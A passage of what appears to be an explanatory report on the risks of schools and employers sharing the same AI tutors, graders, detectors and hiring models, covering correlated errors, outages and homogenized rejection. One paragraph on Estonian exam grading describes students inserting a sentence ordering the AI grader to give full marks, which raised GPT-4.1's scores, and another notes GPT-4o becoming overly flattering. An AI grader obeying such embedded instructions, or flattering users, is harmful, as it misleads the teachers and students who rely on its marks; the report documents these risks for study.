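Administrators usually learn of changes to price or terms before the changes affect pupils, through a contract, an email or a settings page. That gives a district time to object or make other plans, unless administrators learn of the change only after it happens, as several did with Gemini in Classroom.

Price changes can be highly correlated across schools even when everyone expects them. If OpenAI starts charging for ChatGPT for Teachers when its free offer ends in 2028, thousands of schools will face a new cost in the same budget year. They will have had years to prepare, though, and a state that negotiates for all its districts may get a better price than any district could alone.

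Some changes in access come with less warning. In March 2026, Northeastern University told users that its Claude service had intermittent errors and fluctuating usage limits, which it linked to the platform's limitations (IsDown, *Intermittent errors and fluctuating usage limits l Claude.ai*, 2026). A tighter limit can stop a student halfway through an assignment while the provider's status page shows a working service. In June, OpenAI mistakenly suspended some users' accounts (IsDown, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts*, 2026). Only OpenAI, not the users' own IT departments, could reverse the suspensions.

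A policy decision that affects a school's AI service may also come from a company with which the school has no contract. After leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Elon Musk reserved the right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Losing that capacity would not necessarily stop Claude, because Anthropic could move work elsewhere, but universities that had never dealt with SpaceXAI might get slower service or lower usage limits.

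### Does central repair make up for shared failures?

People who think the danger is overstated can point out that a shared service is also quick to repair, because one fix reaches everyone. On 14 July 2026, a change to how OpenAI routed web traffic overloaded part of its system. The company reversed the change, and service returned about 40 minutes after the problem began, according to OpenAI. Few schools could diagnose and repair their own server that quickly.

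In the earlier example, 1,000 schools each have a 2% chance of losing their tutor in a given year. If each runs its own system and needs three school days, or 18 hours of lessons, to repair it, the expected loss across all the schools is 20 × 18 = 360 hours a year. If they share one system that also has a 2% chance of failing but takes three hours to repair, the expected loss is 20 × 3 = 60 hours. On these invented figures, sharing cuts the expected loss to a sixth, even though all 1,000 schools lose their tutor together when the shared system fails.

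This argument is strongest for outages in ordinary lessons, which a teacher can reschedule. It is weaker for a national online exam, where a three-hour failure could force every school to postpone at once. The provider's engineers also set their own priorities, and a fix in the afternoon does not help a class whose exam was in the morning. A central fix also does not always work the first time, as the second wave of disruption on 23 July showed.

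How quickly a fault is corrected also depends on how soon someone notices it. OpenAI took about two days to conclude that GPT-4o had become too flattering, although the behaviour was obvious enough for users to mock it in public. An AI tutor that explains negative numbers slightly wrongly could go unnoticed for much longer. Once the provider corrects the model, every later pupil gets the better explanation, but a teacher still has to identify and reteach the pupils who learned the wrong one.

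## Which mistakes do AI tutors and graders repeat in every classroom?

AI tutors often miss a pupil's faulty reasoning when it happens to produce the right answer. AI graders often mark strong essays too low and weak ones too high, and some mark down people who are still learning the language for their phrasing. These mistakes come from blind spots, which are kinds of input on which a model predictably fails. Every school that uses the same model is exposed to the same blind spots.

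### Why blind spots add up

Random grading errors tend to cancel out over a school career, but an error that the same AI grader repeats in every course does not. Suppose a student writes in a plain style that some teachers like and others dislike. Each teacher's preference moves the student's grade up or down, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 grade points. After ten courses with ten teachers, the effect on the student's average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. If a single AI grader marks the same style down by 0.3 in all ten courses, the student's average is 0.3 too low.

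In any one course, the AI grader may well be fairer than the teacher. If teachers' leanings are normally distributed with an average size of 0.4 points, about 27% of teachers would mark this student down by 0.3 points or more. But there is only about a 3% chance that ten teachers would mark the student down by an average of 0.3 points or more.

Teachers have less of an advantage over a single AI grader if they share the same tastes. If the correlation between any two teachers' leanings is 0.3, the standard deviation after ten courses is about 0.30 instead of 0.16. A student with an unpopular style could then easily lose as much with ten teachers as with one AI grader. A constant bias is also easier to correct once found, because a single adjustment works in every course.

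### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied how well models detect a misconception when the pupil's answer is correct. They used 20,964 expert-labelled answers from Eedi, an online mathematics platform, each with the pupil's short explanation of their method. In 343 of these (about 1.6%), the pupil had reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

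One of the questions was (−8) − (−5), which equals −8 + 5 = −3. A pupil might also get −3 by ignoring the signs, subtracting the smaller number from the larger, and putting a minus sign in front because the question contains negatives. That rule gives −3 again for (−5) − (−8), but the correct answer is −5 + 8 = 3. A tutor that looked only at the first answer would tell the pupil it was correct, and the pupil would have no reason to give up the rule.

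On 61 such cases that the researchers had set aside for testing, Gemini 3 Flash detected the misconception 84% of the time (95% confidence interval, 72% to 91%). T5-small, a much smaller model that they had trained on Eedi answers, detected it 57% of the time (45% to 69%). These rates are imprecise because there were only 61 cases. T5-small almost never had trouble when the answer was wrong, so its weakness was judging the reasoning behind right answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that when T5-small missed a misconception, it had given more weight to the answer than to the explanation.

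Two of the 15 questions produced 71% of the 343 cases in which pupils reached the right answer by a wrong method. One was the subtraction above, and the other asked for A in A/10 = 9/15. The 71% doesn't show which of those cases the models missed. In both questions, a common mistake happens to give the right answer with the numbers chosen. This almost never happened with 2y = 24, because misunderstanding the equation doesn't lead to 12. A platform could therefore prevent many of these cases by changing the numbers in a few questions, and the change would reach every class that uses those questions.

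Imran and Bulathwela estimate that Gemini 3 Flash, when prompted to be more suspicious, would raise roughly four false alarms for every misconception it correctly detected. In a follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), they gave models a mark scheme and let them mark an explanation as too brief to judge. Gemini then detected 70.5% of misconceptions and flagged another 18% of cases as needing clarification. The open model Gemma 4 26B detected 84%, but raised about eight false alarms for each correct detection. Since the instructions changed Gemini's results this much, two tutoring apps that give the same model different instructions could miss different numbers of misconceptions.

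The researchers suggest that a tutor should respond to a doubtful explanation with another question. Here (−5) − (−8) would work well, because the faulty rule gives the wrong answer to it. A false alarm would then mean one extra exercise for the pupil. No pupils have yet tried these follow-up questions.

### Noticing an error and diagnosing it

A tutor that notices a mistake may still misunderstand what caused it. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on both tasks. Mistral-7B was the best at judging whether pupils' replies were right or wrong in a dataset that contained both. But it was the worst at choosing which of 55 misconceptions explained an error, getting at most 25.5% right with any prompt. Qwen3.5-9B got 54.5% right but was middling at detection. A school that chose its tutor by how well it spots errors could end up with one that is poor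 at identifying their causes.

All five models also shared a bias towards judging pupils' replies incorrect. When Lee and colleagues showed them the whole conversation instead of just the pupil's last reply, the share of replies they labelled incorrect rose from 56% to 80% on average, although only about a quarter were incorrect. The share of correct replies they recognised as correct fell from 44% to 20%. An ordinary test might hide this bias, because it looked like an improvement on two other datasets that contained only incorrect replies.

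It is less clear how much a wrong diagnosis harms learning. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the tutors a wrong diagnosis of a simulated pupil's misconception. The simulated pupils then solved a new problem 80.8% of the time, compared with 76.6% when the tutors had the right diagnosis, a difference that could be due to chance. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated pupils may have recovered more easily than real children would. The tutors also showed little variety when they were free to choose a teaching strategy.

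### How closely AI marks match human marks

Studies of essay grading often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts by the square of its size, so a two-grade gap counts four times as much as a one-grade gap. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

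*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies. Agreement between models and human raters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many values were below 0.70, a common benchmark for automated scoring. In one of the studies, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the essays. Most of the studies used older models, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The wide range suggests that a model's accuracy in one school is a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

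Low agreement between an AI grader and human markers can come from a blind spot in the model, random error or inconsistent human markers. Researchers can check for random error by having the model mark the same work several times. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked 165 psychology assignments five times. Depending on the model, between 87% and 99% of assignments received the same degree class every time. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) averaged three marks per essay for a set of Italian psychology essays, and agreement with human markers was still very low. In both cases, having the same model mark the work again would have done little to bring its marks closer to the human ones.

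### Marks bunched in the middle

All three models in the British study bunched their marks in the middle of the scale. When human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models separated them by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. The models gave about 12 points too many to work that humans had marked below 50, and about 12 too few to first-class work, marked 70 or above. They were most accurate on work in the low 60s. The main test used 608 of the 761 assignments collected from three universities.

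Part of this is a statistical effect. Human marks depend somewhat on luck, so work with a very high mark tends to have had a generous marker, and a second human would, on average, also give it less. But a second human's marks would normally be about as spread out as the first's, whereas the models' marks were only 46% to 83% as spread out as the human marks.

When the researchers told the models to avoid bunching their marks, none became more accurate. Stretching the marks afterwards made them as spread out as human marks but increased the average error, because it also magnified the models' mistakes. Bunching would make little difference to an average student, but a student who does first-class work in every course could lose marks each time, as in the example of the ten courses, and drop a degree class.

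Not every model bunches its marks more tightly than human raters do. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) showed seven older models examples that humans had marked, then had the models mark 30 emails written by students of Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 6, Gemini 1.5's marks had a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1.11 and 1.17 for the two human raters. GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's marks were more spread out than the humans'. GPT-4o agreed with the two raters about as well as they agreed with each other. Thirty emails are too few to say much about graders in general, but the results suggest that some bunching depends on the model and the task.

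### Marking down a style of writing

A grader can also be accurate on average and still score one group of writers unfairly. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five open models with human raters on several essay collections. With a full scoring guide, Llama 3.1 70B was almost unbiased on essays by American schoolchildren. On essays by people learning English, all five models were too harsh. Llama marked the learners' grammar about 1 point too low on a scale from 1 to 5, but with a short prompt it marked their essays' cohesion only 0.12 points too low.

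The prompts did not mention that these writers were learning English. Human raters may have made allowances for that, so a prompt that included this might remove some of the harshness. For most combinations of model, prompt and skill, five of the learners' essays were enough to detect the harshness. Kucia and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a grader's bias on a small sample of human-marked essays and correcting for it before use.

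*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of style by changing the wording of answers but not their content. Non-native phrasing lowered essay scores by 1.35 points with one model and 0.90 with another, even though the prompt warned against this kind of bias. It had little effect in mathematics and programming. Some penalty may be fair in essays, since language quality is often part of the grade, but it would be harder to defend in a history essay that is supposed to be graded on its argument.

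In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), a model marked 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test, and gave higher scores to writers whose first language was European and lower scores to those whose first language was East Asian. The mix of essays used to train the model did not explain the difference. The study tested only one model, so other graders may not have this bias.

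### Do different graders make the same mistakes?

All three models in the British study erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. This probably overstates how much error the models share because the researchers compared every model with the same human score, as in the study of résumé ratings. The models' errors still had correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 after the researchers adjusted for the human mark, but this does not fully solve the problem, because three good models would also agree with one another and disagree with a careless human marker.

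*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that two kinds of AI grader with quite different designs were "wrong in the same places". Language models reason in words before deciding whether a piece of work meets a criterion, while decision models return only a probability for each permitted answer. On the 84 errors about which one decision model, Jev, was most confident, language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent.

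Only 12 of those 84 errors involved student work, all of it essays by English learners from one of the collections Kucia and colleagues used. Most of the others concerned chatbots' replies and conversations. The researchers also counted all of Jev's errors on the learner essays and found that the language models repeated them only 8.6 percentage points more often than expected, a much smaller excess than on the other material. Most of the repeated errors on the essays occurred because Jev and the language models rarely gave high scores. About 36% of human raters' scores were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev or any of the language models.

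A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, largely avoided this harshness. It matched the human score on the learner essays 51.0% of the time, almost as often as one human rater matched the others (51.4%) and far more often than the best of the three language models (29.8%). Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why, but the result shows that the bias is avoidable, so schools could look for graders without it.

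### National exam essays in Estonia

The best evidence that AI can grade about as well as people comes from Estonia, which plans to start moving its national exams to computers in 2027. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,545 essays from trial exams in grades 9 and 12. The models scored nine aspects of each essay from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 27 points, and the researchers compared these scores with the average of two human graders' scores.

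In grade 9, GPT-4o's totals differed from the human average by 2.66 points, and 67% fell within the range of the human scores. On some aspects, such as vocabulary, models were about as close to the human average as the individual assessors were, even though the comparison favours the assessors because each one's score makes up half of the average. Results were worse in grade 12, where GPT-4.1's totals differed by 4.97 points and only 36% fell within the human range.

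The table shows how far each model's scores were above or below the human average of about 16 points in grade 9 and 14 in grade 12.

| Model | Grade 9 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | +1.73 |
| GPT-4o | +0.46 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | +4.68 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | not tested |

These models were not all biased in the same direction, so the harshness found in other studies is not universal. But if Estonia used a single model, its bias would affect the whole year group. If that bias added the same number of points to every score, the ranking would not change, and an exam board could subtract the points. The board would have to measure the bias separately for each exam, since Gemini 2.0 Flash was too harsh in grade 9 and too generous in grade 12. Correcting the average would also not help students whose style the model marks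 down.

Human grading is also imperfect. In 2024, 60% of the 96 appeals against scores in the real upper secondary exam raised the mark. Karjus and colleagues suggest pairing one human assessor with one model and having a moderator settle large disagreements. This would keep some of the protection that independent markers provide.

They also found a weakness that students could exploit. GPT-4.1 scored 100 of the essays an average of 6.43 points higher after the researchers added a sentence ordering the grader to give full marks. The prompt had no protection against this trick, though developers can make it harder to carry out. A human assessor would notice the sentence at once, but if every school used the same unprotected grader, students throughout the country could soon use a trick that one of them discovered.

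### From test essays to millions of learners

Researchers have measured how consistently one model repeats its marks and have compared several models on the same work, but none of these studies followed students through years of courses graded by the same model. Millions of learners may be losing or gaining marks in the same way, but this is an inference. It assumes that schools use similar models and instructions, and that teachers accept the marks unchanged.

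If a million answers had the same mix as those on Eedi, about 16,000 would be correct but based on flawed reasoning. An AI tutor that detected 84% of these, as Gemini 3 Flash did, would miss about 2,600. Different tutors with the same detection rate would miss as many in total. Imran and Bulathwela compared how many cases each model detected but did not report whether the models missed the same pupils, so how much a second tutor would help is unknown.

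Replacing a model may not remove a blind spot, since models from different companies and generations have shown similar ones. But few students have the same grader in every course. If an AI grader takes 0.3 points off a student's grade in three of ten courses, and independent teachers grade the other seven, the student's average falls by an expected 0.09 points. Ordinary differences between the seven teachers would cause more variation than that. The bias becomes a larger problem as more courses adopt the same grader, even if its accuracy in each course stays the same.

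## Does a shared model turn the same people away everywhere?

A shared model can make a person more likely to be rejected by every school or firm they apply to. In records from one large hiring vendor, this happened more often than it would have if the decisions were independent. This doesn't necessarily leave more people without a job or a university place, because if schools and firms have a fixed number of places and fill them all, the same number of people miss out whichever models they use. The concern is stronger for decisions that have no quota, such as whether someone passes a test or is accused of cheating.

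### The homogenization ratio

Systemic exclusion means that one person gets the bad outcome from every deployer they deal with. Outcome homogenization is the degree to which this happens more often than independent decisions would produce. The ratio from *Picking on the Same Person*, the 2022 study of shared components, measures it:

homogenization ratio = observed rate of failing everywhere / rate expected from independent decisions

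Suppose the same people apply to three universities, and each university rejects 30% of them. If the universities decide independently, 2.7% of applicants (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) will get no offer. If 12% get no offer instead, that is about 4.4 times as many (0.12/0.027), or 120 out of 1,000 applicants rather than 27. Each university still rejects 30%, so it would see nothing unusual in its own records.

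The highest possible ratio in this example is about 11, when all three universities reject the same 30% of applicants. With ten universities it would be about 50,000, because if their decisions were independent, all ten would reject only about six applicants in a million. Ratios from markets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare, and the observed rate is often more informative.

A high ratio does not prove that anyone made a mistake. Suppose 10% of the applicants lack a required qualification, and all three universities rightly reject them. To reject 30% of applicants overall, each university must also reject two-ninths of the rest. Even if the universities make those further rejections independently, all three will reject about 11% of all applicants, a ratio of 4.1. Nearly all of the 12% in the example could come from correct decisions. Jo and colleagues found the same difficulty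 with exam questions, where how much excess agreement they measured depended on what they counted as independent.

### Commercial systems that fail on the same inputs

Early evidence comes from *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), which analysed an existing audit of commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The systems recognised spoken commands, judged the emotion in a face or decided whether a text was positive or negative. The audit had tested three systems on each of 11 datasets between 2020 and 2022, producing predictions for 1.7 million data points, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023).

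On all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The table's expected rates and last two columns are calculated from the failure rates that Toups and colleagues published.

| Dataset | Task | Expected to fail on all three | Observed | Ratio | Share of the best system's errors that all three made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | spoken commands | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 | 59% |
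| RAFDB | emotion in faces | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4.0 | 54% |
| IMDB | positive or negative text | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 | 32% |
| AMNIST | spoken commands | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 | about 13% |

For someone who needs an alternative, the last column matters more than the ratio. AMNIST has by far the highest ratio because errors on it are so rare, but when the best system misheard an AMNIST recording, another system usually got it right. DIGIT has a much lower ratio, but switching systems there would fail more often than not.

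Toups and colleagues also found that when a system improved, on average only 10% of the improvement came on items that both of its rivals got wrong, although such items made up 27% of those it could have improved on. One Amazon system became more accurate overall and corrected 78 items that all three systems had failed, but it began to fail on 78 others that both rivals already got wrong, so the number of shared failures did not fall. A provider can therefore report higher accuracy while little changes for the people whom every system fails.

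These failures were misread recordings, photographs and texts, and no one lost a job over them. Human experts also fail together. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' judgements overlapped even more, relative to chance, than those of two AI models. But the models' overlap depended on skin tone. They failed together 8.2% more often than expected on the darkest skin and 1.5% less often than expected on the lightest. The dermatologists' overlap did not differ significantly by skin tone. Replacing a shared model with people would not necessarily reduce shared failures, but it could change who is affected.

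### Simulated hiring

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market using résumé ratings from their 20 language models. Each firm ranked the applicants for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

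If all 20 firms used one model with the same job description, they would rank the résumés identically and all reject the same lowest 75%. Using different models therefore prevents most of this exclusion, but leaves far more than if the firms judged independently. Restricting firms to one company's models, or to each company's latest model, made exclusion only somewhat more common. Kim and colleagues point out that some of the excluded résumés may have been poor fits for the job.

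*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, is more reassuring. Its researchers tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all decided against the same person. Changing the prompt also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat. Firms that write their own instructions may therefore disagree more often than the firms in the simulation, which all used the same job description.

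### Real hiring decisions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real decisions from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company trains its models on how an employer's current staff play the games. A model then either recommends an applicant or does not, and the researchers believe employers are very likely to reject anyone it does not recommend.

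Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so independent decisions would have left about 3% with none. The researchers also found more exclusion than expected in a more careful comparison that used each position's own rejection rate. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

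Two employers sometimes used exactly the same model, but very few people applied to both. Most of the excess must have another source, and the games are a likely one. Applicants could play only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused their results for later applications. Someone who played badly was therefore judged on that result for almost a year, even when a different model assessed it. Colleges that accept the same placement test score are linked in a similar way, whatever software each uses.

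The researchers compared these records with an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 applications from invented candidates to 108 large US companies. About as many candidates heard from no employer as would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of applicants rejected everywhere at pymetrics may therefore be specific to centralised screening. However, the economists had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison because employers had few weak candidates to agree on. Real applicants differ in ability, and the researchers had no independent measure of it, so some of the excess at pymetrics may reflect sound judgements.

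Pymetrics didn't shut anyone out of the whole market either. The researchers had the company run 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each person. For most people, the shared vendor meant a longer search. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to positions connected to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

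### The moral objection

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made the best-known moral case against shared decision systems in a 2022 article on what they call algorithmic leviathans. They begin by conceding that a single manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces is following a silly rule but doesn't wrong the people it excludes. They reason that an employer doesn't owe it to strangers to pursue its own interests efficiently.

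Creel and Hellman's view changes when many employers apply the same arbitrary rule through a shared model. The people it rules out then lose access to a large part of working life, and Creel and Hellman argue that a harm of this size needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, because it doesn't help the employers. A rule that helps them has some justification, but perhaps not enough if the exclusion is severe. The objection is stronger when more organizations use the model and when people have a greater need for what those organizations offer.

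This argument does not depend on discrimination by race or sex. If the few graduates of one small college in a model's training data happened to be poor employees, the model may learn to reject everyone from that college, even while it treats the sexes and ethnic groups equally.

### When the number of places is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared model need not leave more people out. In their example, there are three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person, with Firm 1 choosing first, so one candidate will be left without a job whatever the firms do.

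If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and C comes last in two of them. If every order is equally likely, C's chance of being left out is 2/6, or one third. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings. Firm 1's first choice is someone other than C in 24 of them, and in half of those Firm 2 prefers the other remaining candidate to C. C is therefore left out in 12 of the 36 pairs, which is again one third.

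The example also shows why rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by the next. Under a shared ranking, Firm 1 hires the top candidate and Firm 2 hires the runner-up, whom Firm 1 turned down. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) reaches the same conclusion for a market with many firms and applicants. The conclusion follows from its assumption that firms have a fixed number of places and prefer to fill them.

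In Kim and colleagues' simulation of interviews, by contrast, the same popular applicants could each get many interviews. An applicant can accept only one job, so real firms would have to go back to people they had passed over. Kim and colleagues also simulated this, with 60 applicants and 30 firms that had one vacancy each. Sharing a model helped the applicants who found jobs get firms they ranked higher, on average, because a person with a high score received offers from every firm and could choose.

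A shared model also reduced the benefit of sending many applications. When firms ranked people at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. When firms shared a model, that person was only about twice as likely. This could make university admissions fairer, because students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App, a US application service, were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school, according to figures Peng and Garg cite.

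Sharing a model doesn't change how many people are left out, but it can change who they are. In Peng and Garg's theoretical model, sharing makes it more likely that the people left out are ones whom fully informed employers would have hired. Whether a particular group suffers depends on how biased the available models are. Hedden and Raghavan note that if every model ranks some group at the very bottom, a single shared model is certain to shut that group out, while a mixture of models may let some of its members in. If no model is that biased, a single model cannot shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance.

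The pymetrics records suggest something between these extremes. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. US regulators use a guideline that calls for scrutiny when one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. The overall gap was too small to breach this guideline, but 10.6% of individual positions breached it for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

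Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared model would leave the same people jobless year after year, because a good model responds to new qualifications and recent work. Their argument is reasonable for a model that ranks people by their achievements, but less reassuring if the model misjudges people because of something that seldom changes, such as a writer's first language.

### Where there is no quota

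Hedden and Raghavan accept that their result changes if every deployer admits anyone who scores above a fixed mark, since using different models then gives more people at least one acceptance. They set this case aside for hiring because it would mean that using different models creates extra jobs. But it could apply in education, where passing one student need not prevent another from passing.

| Decision | Is there a quota? | What a shared model can change |
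|---|---|---|
| Places at a selective university | Yes | Who misses out |
| Pass mark in a course or language test | Usually not | Who fails, and how many fail everywhere |
| Placement in a remedial class | Sometimes, if classes are full | Who is placed there, and possibly how many are placed there repeatedly |
| Cheating flag | No | Who gets flagged, and how many get flagged repeatedly |

This table is inferred from how the decisions work, and nobody seems to have tested it with data from schools. The arithmetic is the same as in the opening example. Suppose students can meet a writing requirement at any of three colleges, and each college fails 30% of those who try. With independent graders, 2.7% of students would fail at all three. With one shared grader that gives the same essay the same mark, 30% would. The shared result may be right if those students cannot write well enough, but a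 student the grader misjudges would be failed by all three colleges.

Most schoolchildren attend only one school, so a pupil who takes a single placement test is no worse off if another school uses the same model. The problem arises when students change schools, retake a test or take many courses that use the same software.

Cheating flags differ from rejections because a single false accusation can do serious harm. Suppose 1,000 honest students each submit ten essays, and an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, wrongly flags 2% of the essays, or about 200. If its errors are random, about 183 students will get at least one flag, and about 16 of them will get more than one. If it instead flags every essay by the same students because of their style, 20 students will get ten flags each.

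Consistent errors therefore leave most students unaffected but do much more harm to the rest. A teacher may reasonably dismiss one flag as a mistake, but ten flags against the same student look like proof. A second detector is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes. If two detectors each wrongly flag 2% of honest essays, both will flag the same honest essay 0.04% of the time if their errors are independent, but 2% of the time if they err on the same essays.

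### AI-text detectors and non-native writers

Many AI-text detectors measure how predictable a text's wording is, since chatbots tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language often rely on common words too. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven widely used detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. The detectors misclassified more than half of the TOEFL essays as machine-written but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders, according to the results reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). All seven wrongly flagged some of the same TOEFL essays, which had especially predictable wording.

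The researchers then tested whether wording was responsible by having ChatGPT change it. False flags fell sharply when it made the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's, and rose when it simplified the vocabulary in the American pupils' essays. This is strong evidence that style was a cause. It also means, perversely, that students could reduce their risk of a false accusation by having AI rewrite their essays.

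Newer detectors vary widely in how often they wrongly flag human writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. They calculated false-positive rates from manuscripts dated 2018 to 2022, which they treated as written before ChatGPT, so practically every flag was a mistake. Four detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the original manuscripts, three flagged between 16% and 26%, and six flagged at least 88%. If universities all used one of those six, nearly all of these writers would face suspicion everywhere, whereas almost none would if the universities used one of the best four.

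These rates do not show which detector is best, because a detector that never flagged anything would score a perfect 0%. The extreme rates are partly due to the detectors' standard settings, which the researchers left unchanged. All the manuscripts were by non-native speakers, so the study cannot show how much better native speakers would have fared. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

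The company's editors had corrected each manuscript, so the researchers could compare it before and after editing. Editing lowered the false-positive rate of the detector MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%. An author who paid for editing could therefore be less likely to be wrongly flagged at a university that used MAGE and more likely at one that used Fast-DetectGPT. If every university used the same detector, students could at least get consistent advice about editing, but a student whose work it wrongly flagged could be flagged at every university.

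Turnitin, whose detector was not among the 13, disputes that non-native writers face a general disadvantage. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says the company responded to the 2023 findings by reporting that its false positive rates for native and non-native writers differed significantly only on texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it suggests. If so, a university could avoid much of the problem by not using the detector on short answers. The same work mentions anecdotal reports that detectors also mistake autistic people's writing for AI text, but these do not establish how often it happens.

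Adjusting a detector's threshold for the average text may not protect every group from false positives. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single threshold produced very different false-positive rates for different kinds of text, such as encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. The study did not test non-native writing, but it concluded that non-native writers would need their own calibration and test. It also recommended against basing decisions about individuals on a short-text detector alone.

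## Can sharing a more accurate model make decisions worse overall?

Sharing a more accurate model can make decisions worse overall when several firms or colleges choose from the same pool of people. Each may choose better by adopting the shared model, yet together they may recruit weaker people than if each had relied on its own, less accurate judgement. The losses that researchers have calculated are mostly small, and applicants can gain on average. The result doesn't extend to tutoring, because pupils don't compete for a single place.

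### Two firms and one better algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyzes two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Both firms value candidates the same way but see only imperfect rankings of them. Each firm can use its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available, who always accepts. The analysis includes no outages or faulty updates, so any loss arises in normal operation.

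Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking's probability is proportional to φ^d. Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, and φ (phi) is between 0 and 1 and is lower for more accurate rankings. If φ is 0.5 for the human evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, a human evaluator puts A first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm puts A first 59.8% of the time.

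If both firms use human evaluators, the first to choose hires A with probability 4/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 1/7, for an expected value of 17/7, or 2.429. The second firm's evaluator then chooses between the two people left:

- If A has gone, the evaluator prefers B to C two times in three, so the hire is worth 1.667 on average.
- If B has gone, the evaluator prefers A to C 16 times in 21, and the average is 2.524.
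- If C has gone, the evaluator prefers A to B two times in three, and the average is 2.667.

Weighted by how often each case occurs, the second hire is worth 2.054, and the total is 4.483.

If both firms use the algorithm, the first hire is worth 2.472. The second firm takes whoever is second in the same ranking. A and C are equally likely to be second, so the second hire is worth exactly 2 on average, and the total is 4.472.

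The same calculation for every combination gives the expected value of one firm's hire, averaged over the two hiring orders:

| This firm uses | Rival uses a human evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

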